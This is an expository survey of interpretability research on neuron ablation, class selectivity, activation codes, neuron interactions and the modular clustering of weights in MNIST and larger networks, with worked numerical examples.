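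All these experiments fixed neurons at zero. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a neuron at its mean activation did more harm. This may be because many ReLU neurons are usually off. If a neuron outputs 10 on a tenth of the images and 0 on the others, zero is correct 90% of the time, while the neuron never outputs its mean, 1. Their comparison used CIFAR-10 CNNs, and the results on MNIST are mixed. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found that zero did less harm in MNIST MLPs trained with dropout, but that the mean was sometimes better in MLPs trained with a penalty on large weights.

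### Selectivity and ablation damage

Morcos and colleagues then removed neurons one at a time and compared each neuron's selectivity with the resulting rise in test loss. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. On MNIST the correlation was 0.095, and many highly selective neurons had almost no effect when removed. In a single network of 256 hidden neurons, the size they used here, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur by chance about one time in eight.

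On CIFAR-10, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network too, removing selective neurons did no more damage than removing others. Consistent with this, batch normalisation made CIFAR-10 networks more robust to ablation while making their neurons less selective and raising the neurons' mutual information with the class.

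Morcos and colleagues concluded that selective neurons may be unnecessary or even harmful. They also concluded that it may be misleading to study a network through its most selective neurons, or through the images that most excite single neurons. They add that they tested only for preferences for whole classes. A neuron that detects a horizontal stroke at the top would respond to both 5s and 7s, so it would score fairly low on selectivity but could still be important.

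Pooling the neurons of several layers can distort such a correlation. Amjad and colleagues showed this using MNIST MLPs with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, averaging over 50 networks for each training method. They used cumulative ablation, removing neurons in order of a score instead of at random. One score was mutual information, and another was a version of selectivity that compares how often a neuron is on for the digit it responds to most with how often it is on overall.

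When neurons from both layers were ranked together by mutual information with the digit, removing the lowest-ranked ones did more damage than removing neurons at random. When each layer was ranked separately, removing the highest-ranked neurons generally did the most damage. The results differ because first-layer neurons individually carry little information about the digit but supply the features that the second layer uses. Second-layer neurons are individually informative, but many of them duplicate one another.

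A made-up example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose two first-layer neurons have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them adds 5 and 6 errors respectively. Two second-layer neurons have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them adds 1 and 2 errors. Within each layer, removing the more selective neuron adds more errors, but across all four neurons the Spearman correlation between selectivity and added errors is −0.6, an example of Simpson's paradox.

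This plausibly explains the near-zero correlation on MNIST. It cannot explain the CIFAR-10 result, because Morcos and colleagues also computed the CIFAR-10 correlation layer by layer and still found no positive relationship. Batch normalisation may account for the difference. Amjad and colleagues saw a clear effect only in ReLU networks without it, and Morcos and colleagues generally used it in their CNNs.

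Amjad and colleagues also describe a case where no score for single neurons works. Suppose a network has two neurons and two classes, and the class is "yes" if exactly one neuron is on and "no" otherwise. Each neuron alone may have zero mutual information with the class, even though the two together determine it.

### Damage to single classes

Zhou and colleagues agreed that removing one neuron barely changes overall accuracy, but argued that overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. Removing the bed neuron lowered their network's accuracy on bedrooms by 15 points. Because the network distinguished 365 kinds of place, that loss lowers the average by only 0.04 points, and slight gains on other classes can offset it. Removing another neuron, whose top images showed waterfalls, lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer,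 removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

By this measure, selectivity did predict importance. Removing a more selective neuron tended to lower accuracy more on the worst-affected class, even though it lowered overall accuracy less.

Each class had only 200 test images, so the worst of 365 losses could be large by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer into random directions, removed those one at a time, and took the worst loss in the same way. Removing single neurons still did more damage to particular classes than removing random directions did. But a neuron's selectivity is only a rough guide to which class will be worst affected. A classifier given a neuron's selectivity for every class picked the worst-affected one 38% of the time in networks it had not seen, which is far better than guessing among 365 classes but still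 wrong for most neurons.

The objection is weaker on MNIST. With ten classes, losing 15 percentage points of accuracy on one digit lowers overall accuracy by about 1.5 points, or 150 extra errors on the test set, which is hard to overlook. Losses and gains on different digits could still cancel out, so an MNIST study should report the change in accuracy for each digit.

### Training networks to be less selective

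Ablation has a further limitation, which Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, set out to avoid. It removes a neuron from a network whose other weights developed alongside it, so it cannot show whether the network needed to develop selective neurons in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos changed the training instead, by adding the selectivity index to the loss:

loss = −log pₖ − α × (mean selectivity of the neurons)

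A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. In an 18-layer CNN trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a 20-layer CNN trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty could reduce selectivity about twentyfold while lowering accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in both networks.

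Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the penalty had only moved class preferences from single neurons into combinations of neurons. They searched each layer for the most selective combinations and found that these had become less selective too. Compared with the ablation results, this is stronger evidence that image classifiers can work with little class selectivity, at least outside their output layer.

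*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) examines why ordinary training produces selective neurons at all, using a 50-layer CNN trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training images, then fell over the next few passes in the early and middle layers. Penalising selectivity from the start harmed the finished network, but a penalty that began after the first pass made little difference. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that a network starts out nearly linear, so its later layers can directly use crude class preferences in the earlier ones. On this view, many selective neurons in a finished network are left over from early training. In the last group of layers, however, removing selective neurons at any point in training did more damage than removing random ones.

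### Which neurons are on

A network can identify digits even if none of its neurons responds mainly to one digit. Four neurons that are each on for about half of the digits have sixteen possible on/off patterns, enough to give every digit its own. Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, examined such patterns in networks trained on MNIST. For each image, they recorded only whether each neuron's activation was non-zero (1) or zero (0).

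In a ReLU network, this code has a precise meaning. For a network with one hidden layer, the equations given earlier combine into

z = V(s ⊙ (Wx + b)) + c

where s is the code and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. As long as s stays the same, the logits are a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The network therefore works like a large collection of linear classifiers, and the code determines which of them it applies to a given image.

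Srivastava and colleagues plotted the codes of all 10,000 test images from the last hidden layer of an MLP, which had 1,000 neurons. They used t-SNE, which arranges items on a plane so that similar ones lie close together. The codes formed ten clusters, one for each digit, and some 4s that the network misread lay among the 9s. Codes from the same layer of an untrained network formed no visible clusters.

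They then tried to classify each test image from its code alone, by finding the training images with the most similar codes and taking the most common digit among them. Besides ReLU networks, they tested winner-take-all and maxout networks, in which neurons compete in small groups and the code records which ones win.

| Network | Errors, own output | Errors, from codes |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU MLP | 161 | 158 |
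| Winner-take-all MLP | 142 | 154 |
| Maxout MLP | 116 | 131 |
| Maxout CNN | 52 | 65 |

The codes thus preserve nearly all the information about the digit that the networks themselves use. It is less certain how much of this information comes from training, because the comparison with an untrained network was visual and the codes from an untrained first hidden layer showed some structure. Codes from untrained layers might also classify many digits correctly, like Alpaydin's random neurons, so counting their errors would be a better control than comparing them by eye.

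The codes lose more accuracy on harder images. For CIFAR-10, the error rate was 11.4% using the codes and 9.9% using the network's own output. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the rates were 43.6% and 34.5%.

Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026), in *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, describe the codes by algebraic rules. Their small example is a network that answers 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, is on. It has a hidden neuron x₃ that is on if at least one input is on, and another, x₄, that is on only if both are. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the codes (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Those are the allowed codes for the answer 1, and the other fourteen combinations are forbidden. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, the allowed codes satisfy these equations, among others:

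x₄ = 0, 1 − x₃ = 0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ = 0

The last one means that exactly one input is on. The neural ideal of the class is the set of all polynomials that equal zero on every allowed code. Yerrapati and colleagues state a theorem that the network chooses a class if and only if the input's code satisfies all the equations for that class.

The proof assumes that inputs with the same code always get the same answer. This holds in the example, but it can fail in an MNIST network because the codes don't record how strongly each neuron fires. Two images with the same code go through the same linear classifier, which can still classify one as a 4 and the other as a 9.

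For MNIST, Yerrapati and colleagues trained an MLP with hidden layers of 64 and 16 neurons and ten outputs, and collected the allowed codes of each digit from the training images. The 16-neuron layer alone has 65,536 possible codes, but each digit has only about 6,000 training images, so at least about nine-tenths of the codes count as forbidden for every digit, whatever the network has learned. They also prove that the rules stop changing once there are enough training images, but the proof gives no useful limit on how many are needed. If only one image produces a certain code, any sample without that image gives different rules.

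Their more practical results come from simpler measurements. Images of the same digit tended to have similar codes, as in the earlier work. To see what a neuron responds to, they averaged the images that switch it on and subtracted the average of those that leave it off. They also inspected the weights from the 16 neurons to the ten outputs and found that no digit depends on a single neuron. The logit for 3, for example, has a strong positive weight from the third neuron and a negative one from the eighth. This agrees with the small effects of ablating single neurons, although a weight alone does not show how often the neuron is on. The algebra is unlikely to scale to much larger networks, since each added neuron doubles the number of possible codes.

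### Class-specific neurons in larger models

Recent studies of larger models define selectivity in different ways, and the definition seems to affect whether selective neurons matter. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) studied an audio model with 36,864 neurons. They calculated the share of recordings in each class that switched each neuron on, and looked for neurons that fired mainly for a few classes. Angry and happy speech shared 22 of these neurons. Fixing them at zero lowered accuracy on both emotions, while removing 22 random neurons had smaller, scattered effects. When they removed 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz, accuracy improved on country and pop. Removing neurons therefore doesn't always affect accuracy on the classes they respond to most.

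*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) compares three ways of choosing which 28 neurons (about 0.006% of the total) to remove from a language model. Removing neurons whose estimated impact was much higher on examples of a particular task than on random text reduced performance by 17.8%. Removing 28 random neurons, or the 28 with the highest average impact, made almost no difference. The score used to choose the first group measures a neuron's impact as well as its selectivity for a task, while class selectivity doesn't measure impact.

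Important neurons can also be more concentrated in one part of a model than in another. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports ablations in a model that describes pictures. For images of dogs, removing 70 neurons from the component that links vision to language reduced the match between picture and description by 30%. In the vision component, a similar reduction required removing 20,000 neurons.

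Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, found a clear case of selective neurons that matter little. They studied a model that reconstructs radar images, which contain a grainy noise called speckle. The model has 36 neurons that respond selectively to speckle even when parts of the image are hidden. When Singh and Krishna ran the model on a noisy image but gave these neurons the activations they would have had on a clean one, the reconstruction became slightly worse. Doing the same with 64 other neurons, chosen for their estimated effect on the output, recovered 44% of the quality lost to the noise. Almost all of that gain remained when they held the speckle neurons at their noisy values.

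Selective neurons also seem to become a smaller part of a model as it grows. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons with closely matching activations in separately trained models, using language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. The matching neurons were more selective in larger models, but their number grew only as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matching ones, so their share falls by about 60%. Untrained models had few matches and no such trend. A method that examines only the matching neurons would cover a smaller share of a larger model.

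## Removing neurons one and two at a time from a 20-neuron layer

In a layer with hundreds of neurons, removing one usually makes little difference to accuracy. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) studied a much smaller MLP, in which removing one neuron can nearly halve accuracy. The network has 784 inputs, hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons, and 10 outputs. It has no biases, and 15,680 of its 15,980 weights lead into the first hidden layer. It classifies 94.64% of the test digits correctly.

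The researchers ablated a first-layer neuron by setting its 784 incoming weights to zero. Without a bias, the neuron's weighted sum is then zero on every image, and so is its ReLU activation. They left all other weights unchanged and measured how accuracy changed, both overall and for each digit.

Removing neuron 12 lowers accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, to about half. Accuracy falls by more than 80 points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, which together account for at least about three-quarters of the loss. Neuron 12 must be active on most images of those digits, because removing a neuron that is already at zero changes nothing. But the ablation doesn't show whether the neuron raises the logit of the correct digit or lowers that of a competing one.

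Other neurons have narrower or weaker effects. Removing neuron 19 lowers accuracy by 11.6 percentage points, mostly because of errors on the digit 1. Removing neuron 6 lowers accuracy by only 1.4 points, but that is about 140 more misclassified images, far more than the few extra errors needed to show that two versions of a network differ.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a finding from the 1980s, known as graceful degradation, that a damaged network's performance tends to decline gradually. Neuron 12 is a clear exception, since it makes up 5% of its layer but removing it eliminates almost half of the correct answers.

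Meyes and colleagues used t-SNE plots to see which images the ablations affected. They computed the plots from the images themselves, not from the network's activations, so the plots can't show how an ablation changed the activations inside the network. They can show that a neuron matters for one way of writing a 4 and not for another, because the two styles lie in different places on the plot.

### Why a digit can gain from an ablation

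Removing neuron 3 lowers overall accuracy by 25.4 percentage points but raises accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points, or about 51 of the 892 fives in the test set.

Removing a neuron can correct a wrong answer because a neuron affects several logits at once, and the network picks the digit with the highest logit. Suppose that for a carelessly written 5, the logit for 5 is 2.6 and the logit for 6 is 2.9, so the network wrongly answers 6. If the neuron contributes 0.1 to the logit for 5 and 0.6 to the logit for 6, removing it lowers them to 2.5 and 2.3, and the network correctly answers 5.

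The gain may also come from the damaged network answering "5" more often, whatever the image. A network that answered "5" to every image would get all the fives right. Removing neuron 3 adds about 2,500 wrong answers on balance, and if many of them are "5", this explains the gain. The column for 5 in the confusion matrix shows how many are.

The same check would be useful for the audio model that became better at recognising country and pop after it lost neurons for classical music and jazz. Kawamura and colleagues suggest that the model had relied on those neurons too heavily and misclassified some recordings as a result. Removing the same number of random neurons did not change how well the model recognised the genres.

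### Pairs of neurons and backup

Meyes and colleagues also removed neurons two at a time, because single ablations can miss neurons that compensate for each other. For some pairs, including neurons 4 and 16 and neurons 5 and 10, removing both caused a larger loss than the sum of the two single losses, which they took as evidence of redundancy.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) gives a formula for the excess, called the interaction of neurons i and j:

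I(i, j) = Δ({i, j}) − Δ({i}) − Δ({j})

Here Δ is the effect of intervening on the neurons in the curly brackets, which in this case is the damage from removing them.

A made-up example shows how backup produces a positive interaction. Neurons A and B both support the answer 4. The table gives their contributions to the lead, which is the logit for 4 minus the highest other logit. The network reads an image of a 4 correctly if the lead is positive.

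| Image of a 4 | From A | From B | From other neurons | Lead | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Third | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Fourth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Removing A causes one error, removing B causes none, and removing both causes three. The interaction is 3 − 1 − 0 = 2. It comes from the first two images, where either neuron is enough for a correct answer.

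But the example also shows that a positive interaction is weak evidence of duplication. On every image, removing both neurons lowers the lead by exactly the sum of their contributions. The extra errors appear only because an image isn't misclassified until its lead drops below zero. Any two neurons that support the same digit can produce a positive interaction, even if one responds to the upright of the 4 and the other to its crossbar. To show that neurons 4 and 16 duplicate each other, one would have to find that they respond to the same images, or that the interaction is still positive when Δ measures logits instead of errors.

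Interactions can be negative too. If removing either of two neurons makes the network misread the same images, removing both may do no more damage than removing one.

Some experiments on language models measure logits instead of accuracy. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) examines GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task where it must complete a year so that it is later than a given year. Ablating one of its early MLP layers lowers the difference between the relevant logits by 0.374, and ablating the next lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, and the cut-off in accuracy can't explain this excess.

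Comparing against random sets of components helps show whether such an excess is unusual. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) also uses GPT-2 small, on sentences that the model must complete with the right name. Removing three attention heads (components that move information between words) that supply the name reduces the correct name's lead of 2.57 by only 0.28, because backup heads remain. Removing the main and backup heads together does far more damage than the sum of the single removals. For random sets of the same number of heads, the damage is roughly additive.

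In large models, the backup may also become more active after an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer increases another's effect on the output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds that this compensation is incomplete. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) attributes much of it to one component already counteracting another in the intact model.

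A neuron in the first layer of the small MLP can't change its activations to compensate for the removal of another neuron in that layer. Each neuron receives only the pixels as input, so neuron 16 has the same activations whether or not neuron 4 is there. If one of them does back up the other, it must already serve the same function in the intact network.

Tests of pairs also miss larger groups. If any one of three neurons is enough for a correct answer, removing two of them does no damage. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) therefore tests all 64 combinations of six neurons involved in predicting "an" before a vowel. The group still works well after any single neuron is removed. In another group, which copies earlier text, removing a single neuron raises the average divergence in the model's predictions from 0.05 to 7.37.

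The 20-neuron layer has 190 pairs of neurons and 1,048,576 combinations of any size. Testing all of them is feasible because the first layer's activations need to be computed only once and only 300 weights come after that layer.

### Weight changes during training

The neuron numbers apply only to this network, since training from another random start would produce different neurons. Meyes and colleagues trained 20 networks and examined all 400 first-layer neurons to find a more general pattern. The neurons whose incoming weights had changed most during training tended to be the most important.

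At each training step, the change to an incoming weight is proportional to how strongly the neuron's activation affects the loss. A neuron with large outgoing weights therefore tends to change faster, and removing it tends to do more damage for the same reason. So a neuron that changed a lot isn't necessarily important because of the change itself. The amount of change may still be a useful indicator of importance, because anyone who saved the initial weights can calculate it without running any images.

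The final size of a weight is a less reliable guide to its importance. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) removed single weights, not whole neurons, from classifiers of colour photographs. They compared the largest 10% of weights with the 10% whose removal affected accuracy most. The two sets overlapped by about 25% at most; roughly 10% would be expected if size and importance were unrelated.

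### Recovery after further training

Meyes and colleagues repeated the ablations on VGG-19, a CNN with 19 weight layers, trained on photographs from ImageNet. Some layers were more sensitive than others to losing filters. With further training, the damaged network could recover even with about 80% of a layer's filters missing. In VGG-19's widest convolutional layers, which have 512 filters, that leaves about 100.

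Recovery shows only that the remaining filters can learn to do the task. If they could already do it, accuracy would stay high immediately after the ablation. If accuracy falls and then returns with training, the remaining weights may have learned the missing features from scratch. A fair comparison would be a network trained from the start with only 20% of the filters in that layer.

Recovery also depends on which parts of the network are removed. When Chen and colleagues removed the largest 10% of weights and retrained the rest, accuracy stayed 10–20% below its original level. They traced the permanent damage to a narrow band of weights around the largest 0.1%.

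### Lost information and unfamiliar activations

The 44.5 points lost by removing neuron 12 may overstate how much information the neuron provides, because some of the loss may come from the unusual state that the ablation creates in the layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which can make the network treat a 4 like some other digit, or put it into a state that no training image produced. To reduce spoofing, they fix the component at the constant that does the least damage:

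a* = argminₐ (average loss with the component fixed at a)

"Optimal ablation for interpretability" replaces a component's output with a*, the constant that does the least damage to the model's performance. In GPT-2 small, on a task that requires predicting the correct name, replacing the median component with a* did only 11.1% as much damage as zeroing it and 33.0% as much as using its mean. So most of the damage measured by zeroing a typical component or using its mean came from the choice of replacement value. These figures may not carry over to an MNIST network, where ReLU neurons often output zero. For the 20-neuron layer, a* is a single number per neuron, and one could find it by trying a range of values.

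*Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up study, provides some evidence that a network can retain information after damage that lowers its accuracy. The researchers trained the same CNN design on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Kuzushiji-MNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. The network has three convolutional layers of 64 filters and two fully connected layers of 512 neurons. This time they plotted activations as well as images, using UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE.

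Removing filters from the first convolutional layer of the network for Japanese characters lowered accuracy on one character class by 30.9 points, but the classes were about as well separated in the later hidden layers as before. The misread images formed separate clusters until the output layer. The plots for the other two datasets showed similar effects. The later weights may therefore have been unable to use information that was still there, although a two-dimensional plot can hide small changes in activations.

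Meyes and colleagues also removed a random half of the neurons in a layer, repeated this 100 times, and averaged the effect on each class. On MNIST, the digit 7 lost the most accuracy and the digit 3 the least. They suggest that the network may use more of its neurons for 7s, or that it may store the features of 3s more redundantly. These explanations have nearly opposite implications for how many neurons serve the digit 3, and random ablation can't distinguish them. The digits that the intact network misread most often did not lose significantly more accuracy, but a correlation over ten digits can only detect a strong effect.

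Activation, class selectivity and ablation damage picked out different groups of neurons, and the researchers concluded that none of these measures is enough to establish a neuron's importance. They added that removing single neurons doesn't show whether a neuron is important in itself or belongs to an important path through the network.

### Lower bounds on ablation damage

In *Shannon observables*, Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) calculate how much damage is unavoidable when a neuron is missing. They trained ten MNIST MLPs, each with five hidden layers, three of them only five neurons wide. The networks round every activation to one of eight levels, so the researchers could count how often each activation pattern occurred on the 60,000 training images. Test accuracy averaged 95.5%.

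For each neuron i, they define its vulnerability as

vᵢ = I(Xᵢ; Y | X₋ᵢ) / I(X; Y)

Y is the digit, X is the list of activations in the layer, and X₋ᵢ is the same list without neuron i. The denominator is the mutual information between the layer and the digit, in bits. The numerator is the amount of that information lost when neuron i is removed.

If two neurons always have identical activations, both have a vulnerability of 0, because either can replace the other. In the earlier example where the class is "yes" if exactly one of two neurons is on, each neuron has a vulnerability of 1, even though neither provides any information about the class on its own. Vulnerability handles both cases because it measures a neuron in the context of the rest of its layer.

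Removing neuron i raises the uncertainty about the digit by vᵢ × I(X; Y) bits, whatever constant replaces the neuron. No later layers, however well trained, can undo this. From this, Gutknecht and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate p after the ablation:

h(p) + p log₂ 9 ≥ H(Y | X) + vᵢ I(X; Y)

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), for p up to 0.9. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains even with the whole layer intact. Suppose the intact layer identifies the digit perfectly, so that H(Y | X) is 0 and I(X; Y) is about 3.32 bits. If a neuron has a vulnerability of 0.1, removing it loses 0.33 bits, and the error rate must be at least 3.5%.

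The real damage can be much greater, because the later layers keep weights that suited the intact layer. Gutknecht and colleagues show that the increase in loss has exactly two parts:

increase in loss = vᵢ I(X; Y) + increase in decoder mismatch

Decoder mismatch is the extra loss caused by later layers not making the best use of the activations they receive. This part may be the larger one.

In the experiment, they fixed each neuron in the five-neuron layers at zero and measured the accuracy on test images. The average loss ranged from 2.8% to 16.9%. They then compared several measures by how well they predicted this damage within each layer, using Spearman's correlation over 50 neurons:

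| Measure | First five-neuron layer | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Size of incoming weights | 0.36 | −0.25 | 0.27 |
| Size of outgoing weights | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Spread of activations | 0.40 | −0.25 | 0.20 |

Only vulnerability had a significant correlation in all three layers. The results for incoming weights don't contradict the finding from the 20 networks, which was about the change in weights during training in a layer connected directly to the pixels. But they are a reason to repeat that check on deeper layers.

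Gutknecht and colleagues also trained networks with a form of dropout that set one random neuron in a five-neuron layer to zero for each image. Removing a neuron from that layer then reduced accuracy by less than 0.3%. Training can therefore make any single neuron dispensable, even in a layer of five. The dropout could have reduced both parts of the damage by spreading information across neurons and preparing the later layers for a missing one.

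Vulnerability is harder to use on wider layers. Five neurons with eight levels each have 32,768 possible patterns, but 20 have more than 10¹⁸. With that many, nearly every training image would have its own pattern, even with one neuron missing. The pattern would identify the image and therefore the digit, so every neuron's vulnerability would be close to zero. But no later layer could use such patterns to read the digit in new images. Gutknecht and colleagues found zero vulnerability in every layer of a network they trained to compress pictures of faces through a 128-neuron layer.

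A more practical test for the 20-neuron layer is to remove neuron 12 and retrain the 300 weights that come after it. If accuracy on the test images recovers most of the 44.5 points it lost, the other 19 neurons already carried most of the information, and accuracy originally fell largely because the later weights could not use it.

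## Groups of strongly connected neurons and what they do

In a layer of 256 neurons, a researcher can test every pair by removing one pair at a time, since there are only 32,640. But the layer has about 10²⁵ groups of sixteen, so the researcher has to choose which larger groups to test. They could choose neurons whose strongest connections are with one another. Engineers often build complicated systems out of modules, parts that interact little with the rest, so that people can understand each part separately. If training also produces modules, the weights alone might be enough to identify them.

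### Turning a network into a graph

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) treats an MLP as a graph, in which the pixels, neurons and ten logits are points joined by links of different strengths. The strength of a link is the absolute value of the weight between its two points, and biases are ignored. Neurons in the same layer have no links between them, so they can end up in the same group only because they have strong links to the same neurons in neighbouring layers. In a CNN, each filter is a point, and the strength of a link is the sum of the absolute values of the weights that one filter applies to another's output map.

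Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, also built graphs from activations. They ran images through the network and computed Spearman's correlation between the pre-ReLU values of each pair of neurons. The strength of each link is the squared correlation. Links can connect neurons in the same layer or in any two layers.

### The normalised cut

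A good division of a graph into groups cuts few strong links. The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures this for groups X₁ to Xₖ:

n-cut = W₁ / vol(X₁) + … + Wₖ / vol(Xₖ)

Wᵢ is the total strength of the links leading out of group Xᵢ. vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of the link strengths of every point in the group, so a link between two points in the group counts twice.

Suppose a network has two pixels, p and q, and two neurons, r and s. The weights are 4 from p to r, −4 from q to s, and 1 from both p to s and q to r. For each pixel and neuron, the absolute values of its weights add up to 5.

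| Groups | Strength of the cut links | n-cut |
|---|---|---|
| {p, r} and {q, s} | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4 |
| {p, s} and {q, r} | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8/10 + 8/10 = 1.6 |
| {p} and {q, r, s} | 4 + 1 = 5 | 5/5 + 5/15 = 1.33 |

The division by volume penalises groups like {p}, which are cheap to cut off only because they are small.

The n-cut divided by the number of groups is the probability that a random link from a random group leads out of that group. We pick the group with equal chances, then pick one of its points' links with a chance proportional to the link's strength, counting internal links twice as before. In the best division above, this probability is 0.4/2 = 20%.

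No fast method is known for finding the lowest n-cut in a large graph, so Filan and colleagues used an approximation called spectral clustering:

1. Put the strengths of all links in a table A, and put each point's total on the diagonal of a second table D.
2. Find the k lists u, with one number per point, that satisfy (D − A)u = λDu for the smallest values of λ.
3. Use each point's k numbers as its coordinates, and group points that lie close together.

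A small λ means that strongly linked points have similar numbers. In the example, the smallest λ is 0, where every point has the same number. The next smallest is 0.4, where p and r have the number 1 and q and s have −1, and grouping the points by these values recovers the best division.

### How far MNIST networks divide into clusters

Filan and colleagues trained MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. They then trained them further while gradually pruning (removing) weights until 90% were gone. They divided each network into 12 clusters.

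A few large weights among many small ones can make even a random network easy to divide into clusters. As a control, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer, clustered the shuffled network, and repeated this 50 times. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffled versions, its low n-cut depends on how the weights are arranged and not just on their sizes. The table gives averages over five networks for each training method. The L1 penalty adds the sum of the absolute weights to the loss, and the L2 penalty adds the sum of the squared weights.

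| Training | Unpruned | Unpruned, shuffled | Pruned | Pruned, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout or penalty | 10.02 | 10.17 | 8.88 | 9.18 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 8.35 | 9.25 |
| L2 penalty | 9.64 | 9.39 | 8.34 | 8.60 |
| L1 penalty | 9.06 | 6.50 | 10.06 | 2.72 |

Each network in the top two rows had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled versions. After pruning, this was also true of three of the five networks with an L2 penalty, but of none with an L1 penalty.

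The clusters are far from separate. An n-cut of 8.35 means a link picked as described above leads out of its cluster 70% of the time, compared with about 86% in an untrained network. An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), calls the trained networks "rather monolithic". It used four clusters and 320 shuffles. Seven of ten MNIST networks trained without dropout had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles, as did all ten trained with dropout. With only two clusters, none did.

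In *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* (2022), Lange grouped neurons by how they respond to inputs or affect outputs, and also found that dropout made MLPs much more modular. This is surprising because dropout discourages reliance on single neurons, so one would expect each neuron to draw on many others, which would blur the clusters.

The shuffled L1 networks probably have very low n-cuts because the penalty pushes most weights towards zero and shuffling scatters the few large ones, leaving small groups of neurons only weakly connected to the rest. A working network can't split up this way because it needs strong paths from the pixels to the logits. Some networks trained with the L2 penalty did have small, nearly disconnected groups and n-cuts close to zero. Filan and colleagues retrained them until this stopped happening, so the L2 row describes a selected set of networks.

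To test whether clusters come from learning or from training alone, they also trained MLPs on randomly labelled images of random noise. With 60,000 images, the networks learned nothing, and after pruning their n-cuts were no lower than those of their shuffled versions. With 3,000 images, the networks trained without dropout memorised every label, and all ten had lower n-cuts than every one of their shuffled versions. Their average n-cut was 8.75, about as low as on MNIST. Noise has no strokes or loops for a cluster to represent, so a low n-cut is not evidence that clusters correspond to meaningful parts of a task.

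A task with separable parts can make clusters more distinct. Filan and colleagues put two narrowed digits side by side in one image and trained MLPs to output the last digit of their sum. After pruning, the networks had an average n-cut of 8.46, compared with 9.18 for shuffled versions (a lower n-cut means more distinct clusters). When both halves always showed the same digit and the network only had to classify it, the averages were closer, at 8.92 for the trained networks and 9.04 for the shuffled versions. Hod and colleagues clustered the first layer of networks trained on the adding task and found that almost every cluster responded mainly to one half of the image, unlike random groups of neurons.

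Mixing two kinds of image in one dataset did not have this effect. MLPs trained both to classify MNIST digits and to count vertical lines in pictures had n-cuts between those of networks trained on either task alone. If separate parts of the network had handled the two kinds of image, the n-cut should have been lower than both.

The MNIST results also depend on the type of network. Small CNNs trained without a penalty or dropout were never more clusterable than all their shuffled versions, whether or not they were pruned. Among the CNNs trained on MNIST, only unpruned ones with an L2 penalty were more clusterable than all their shuffled versions.

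MLPs can be made much more modular with almost no loss of accuracy. Before training, Filan and colleagues randomly assigned each hidden neuron one of ten tags, then multiplied weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. After ordinary training and pruning, these networks had an average n-cut of 5.75 and classified 98.3% of the test digits correctly, compared with 98.4% for networks without tags.

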